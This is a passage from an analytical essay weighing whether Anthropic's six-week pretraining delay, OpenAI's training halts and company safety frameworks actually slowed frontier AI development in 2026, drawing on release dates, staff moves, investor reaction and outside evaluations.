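Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month lead. It is about 46% of a three-month lead over an American rival.

Those percentages are upper estimates if Anthropic can make up some of the time. Its staff can prepare data or improve training methods while they wait, and the chips can do other work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. That would protect against an outright lie, but an employee might see nothing to report if the wait fell in a gap already in the schedule.

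Outside evaluators with the kind of access that METR had could ask for a training schedule from before the decision and a log of how Anthropic used its pretraining chips between November and January. Both would help to answer the question. Evaluators could also ask what standard of security and alignment the model has to meet. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. If the company set that standard in advance, an evaluator could check whether it met the standard before ending the delay.

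The staff moves are better evidence than a delay that Anthropic gave something up. Amodei said that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. A delay ends on a certain date, but the teams that build the next model will still be without these people.

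Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%. If investors had thought the company was giving up a large part of its lead, the price should have fallen. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough against encryption, which could also have raised the price.

### Whether the frontier slowed down

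If a company delays a model when a rival is close behind, the frontier is delayed by less time than the company is. Suppose company A plans to release a model on 1 March and company B will release an equally capable one on 1 April. If A waits six weeks, until 12 April, the public can still use B's model from 1 April, so the frontier is delayed by 31 days rather than 42. If B had planned to release on 8 March, the frontier would have been delayed by only a week.

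OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed development in the second half of 2026, without agreeing to do so. OpenAI responded to its own models and accidents, and Amodei called Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral". OpenAI's two training halts totaled 25 days, and Anthropic delayed pretraining for at least 42. OpenAI's largest run was on hold for longer than the company's first halt. The companies paused at different times, so each kept working while the other waited. Anthropic had released version 5.1 of its Fable and Mythos models by 1 September, while OpenAI was still moving Astra work to more secure systems.

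Releases lag behind training. A halt in reinforcement learning in August, or in pretraining in November, may not affect what customers get until 2027, so the autumn's launches can't show that the halts failed. The pace of releases is still the most obvious evidence that little has changed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, 75 days later. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable between June and November, along with Opus 5.5.

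The speed of research is a bigger problem for the view that commitments have slowed development. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the company kept up that rate for 46 weeks of a year and made no progress in the other six, it would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in about 1.77 years. Amodei had never promised a dramatic slowdown, and he wrote in September that even at a slower pace, "progress will still seem fast".

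Whether such a delay is long enough depends on what the time is for. Six weeks may be plenty to fix a known weakness in the security around a model's weights. But Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from superintelligent AI very small, and if it took five years, six weeks would be about 2% of that time.

Release dates also don't show what a company has built but not released. Suppose a company trains a model far more powerful than its public ones, then holds it back after its staff come to doubt that anyone could release it safely. The model could still be stolen, or the company could lose control of it. A commitment that applied only at release would take effect too late to prevent either.

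### Rules, accidents and discretion

The longer halts resulted more from accidents and executives' choices than from binding rules. Anthropic's delay went beyond what its policy seems to have required. OpenAI's September halt followed an incident, and its August pause had mixed causes. In September OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards, so the company decides how long the halt lasts. It also expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

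Developers can show real restraint at their own discretion, but this restraint is hard to predict or attribute to a commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that outside pressure can force Anthropic's decisions in ways that aren't obvious. In November the company faced public criticism from more than 1,000 signatories, protests at its headquarters and calls for new laws, some of which would let governments halt development. Any of these could have encouraged it to wait, whether or not it had a safety policy.

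Defenders of frameworks can reply that a decision to stop requires not only willing executives but also a test, a definition of what counts as dangerous, and a procedure for telling the people in charge. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the Critical level. In August 2026, its staff issued a public warning within days of getting new test results. Without the framework, they might have spent those days arguing about what to measure. Anthropic's threshold was similarly useful to people outside the company, because METR had a specific claim to check and investors could notice when the wording changed.

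This is a real effect, though smaller than that of a binding pause. It also helps explain why some thresholds cause delays and others don't. Anthropic had described the ASL-3 safeguards in advance and had them ready when the model was. OpenAI's framework had left the safeguards for the Critical level for later, so the company had to design and install them while much of its work on Astra was on hold.
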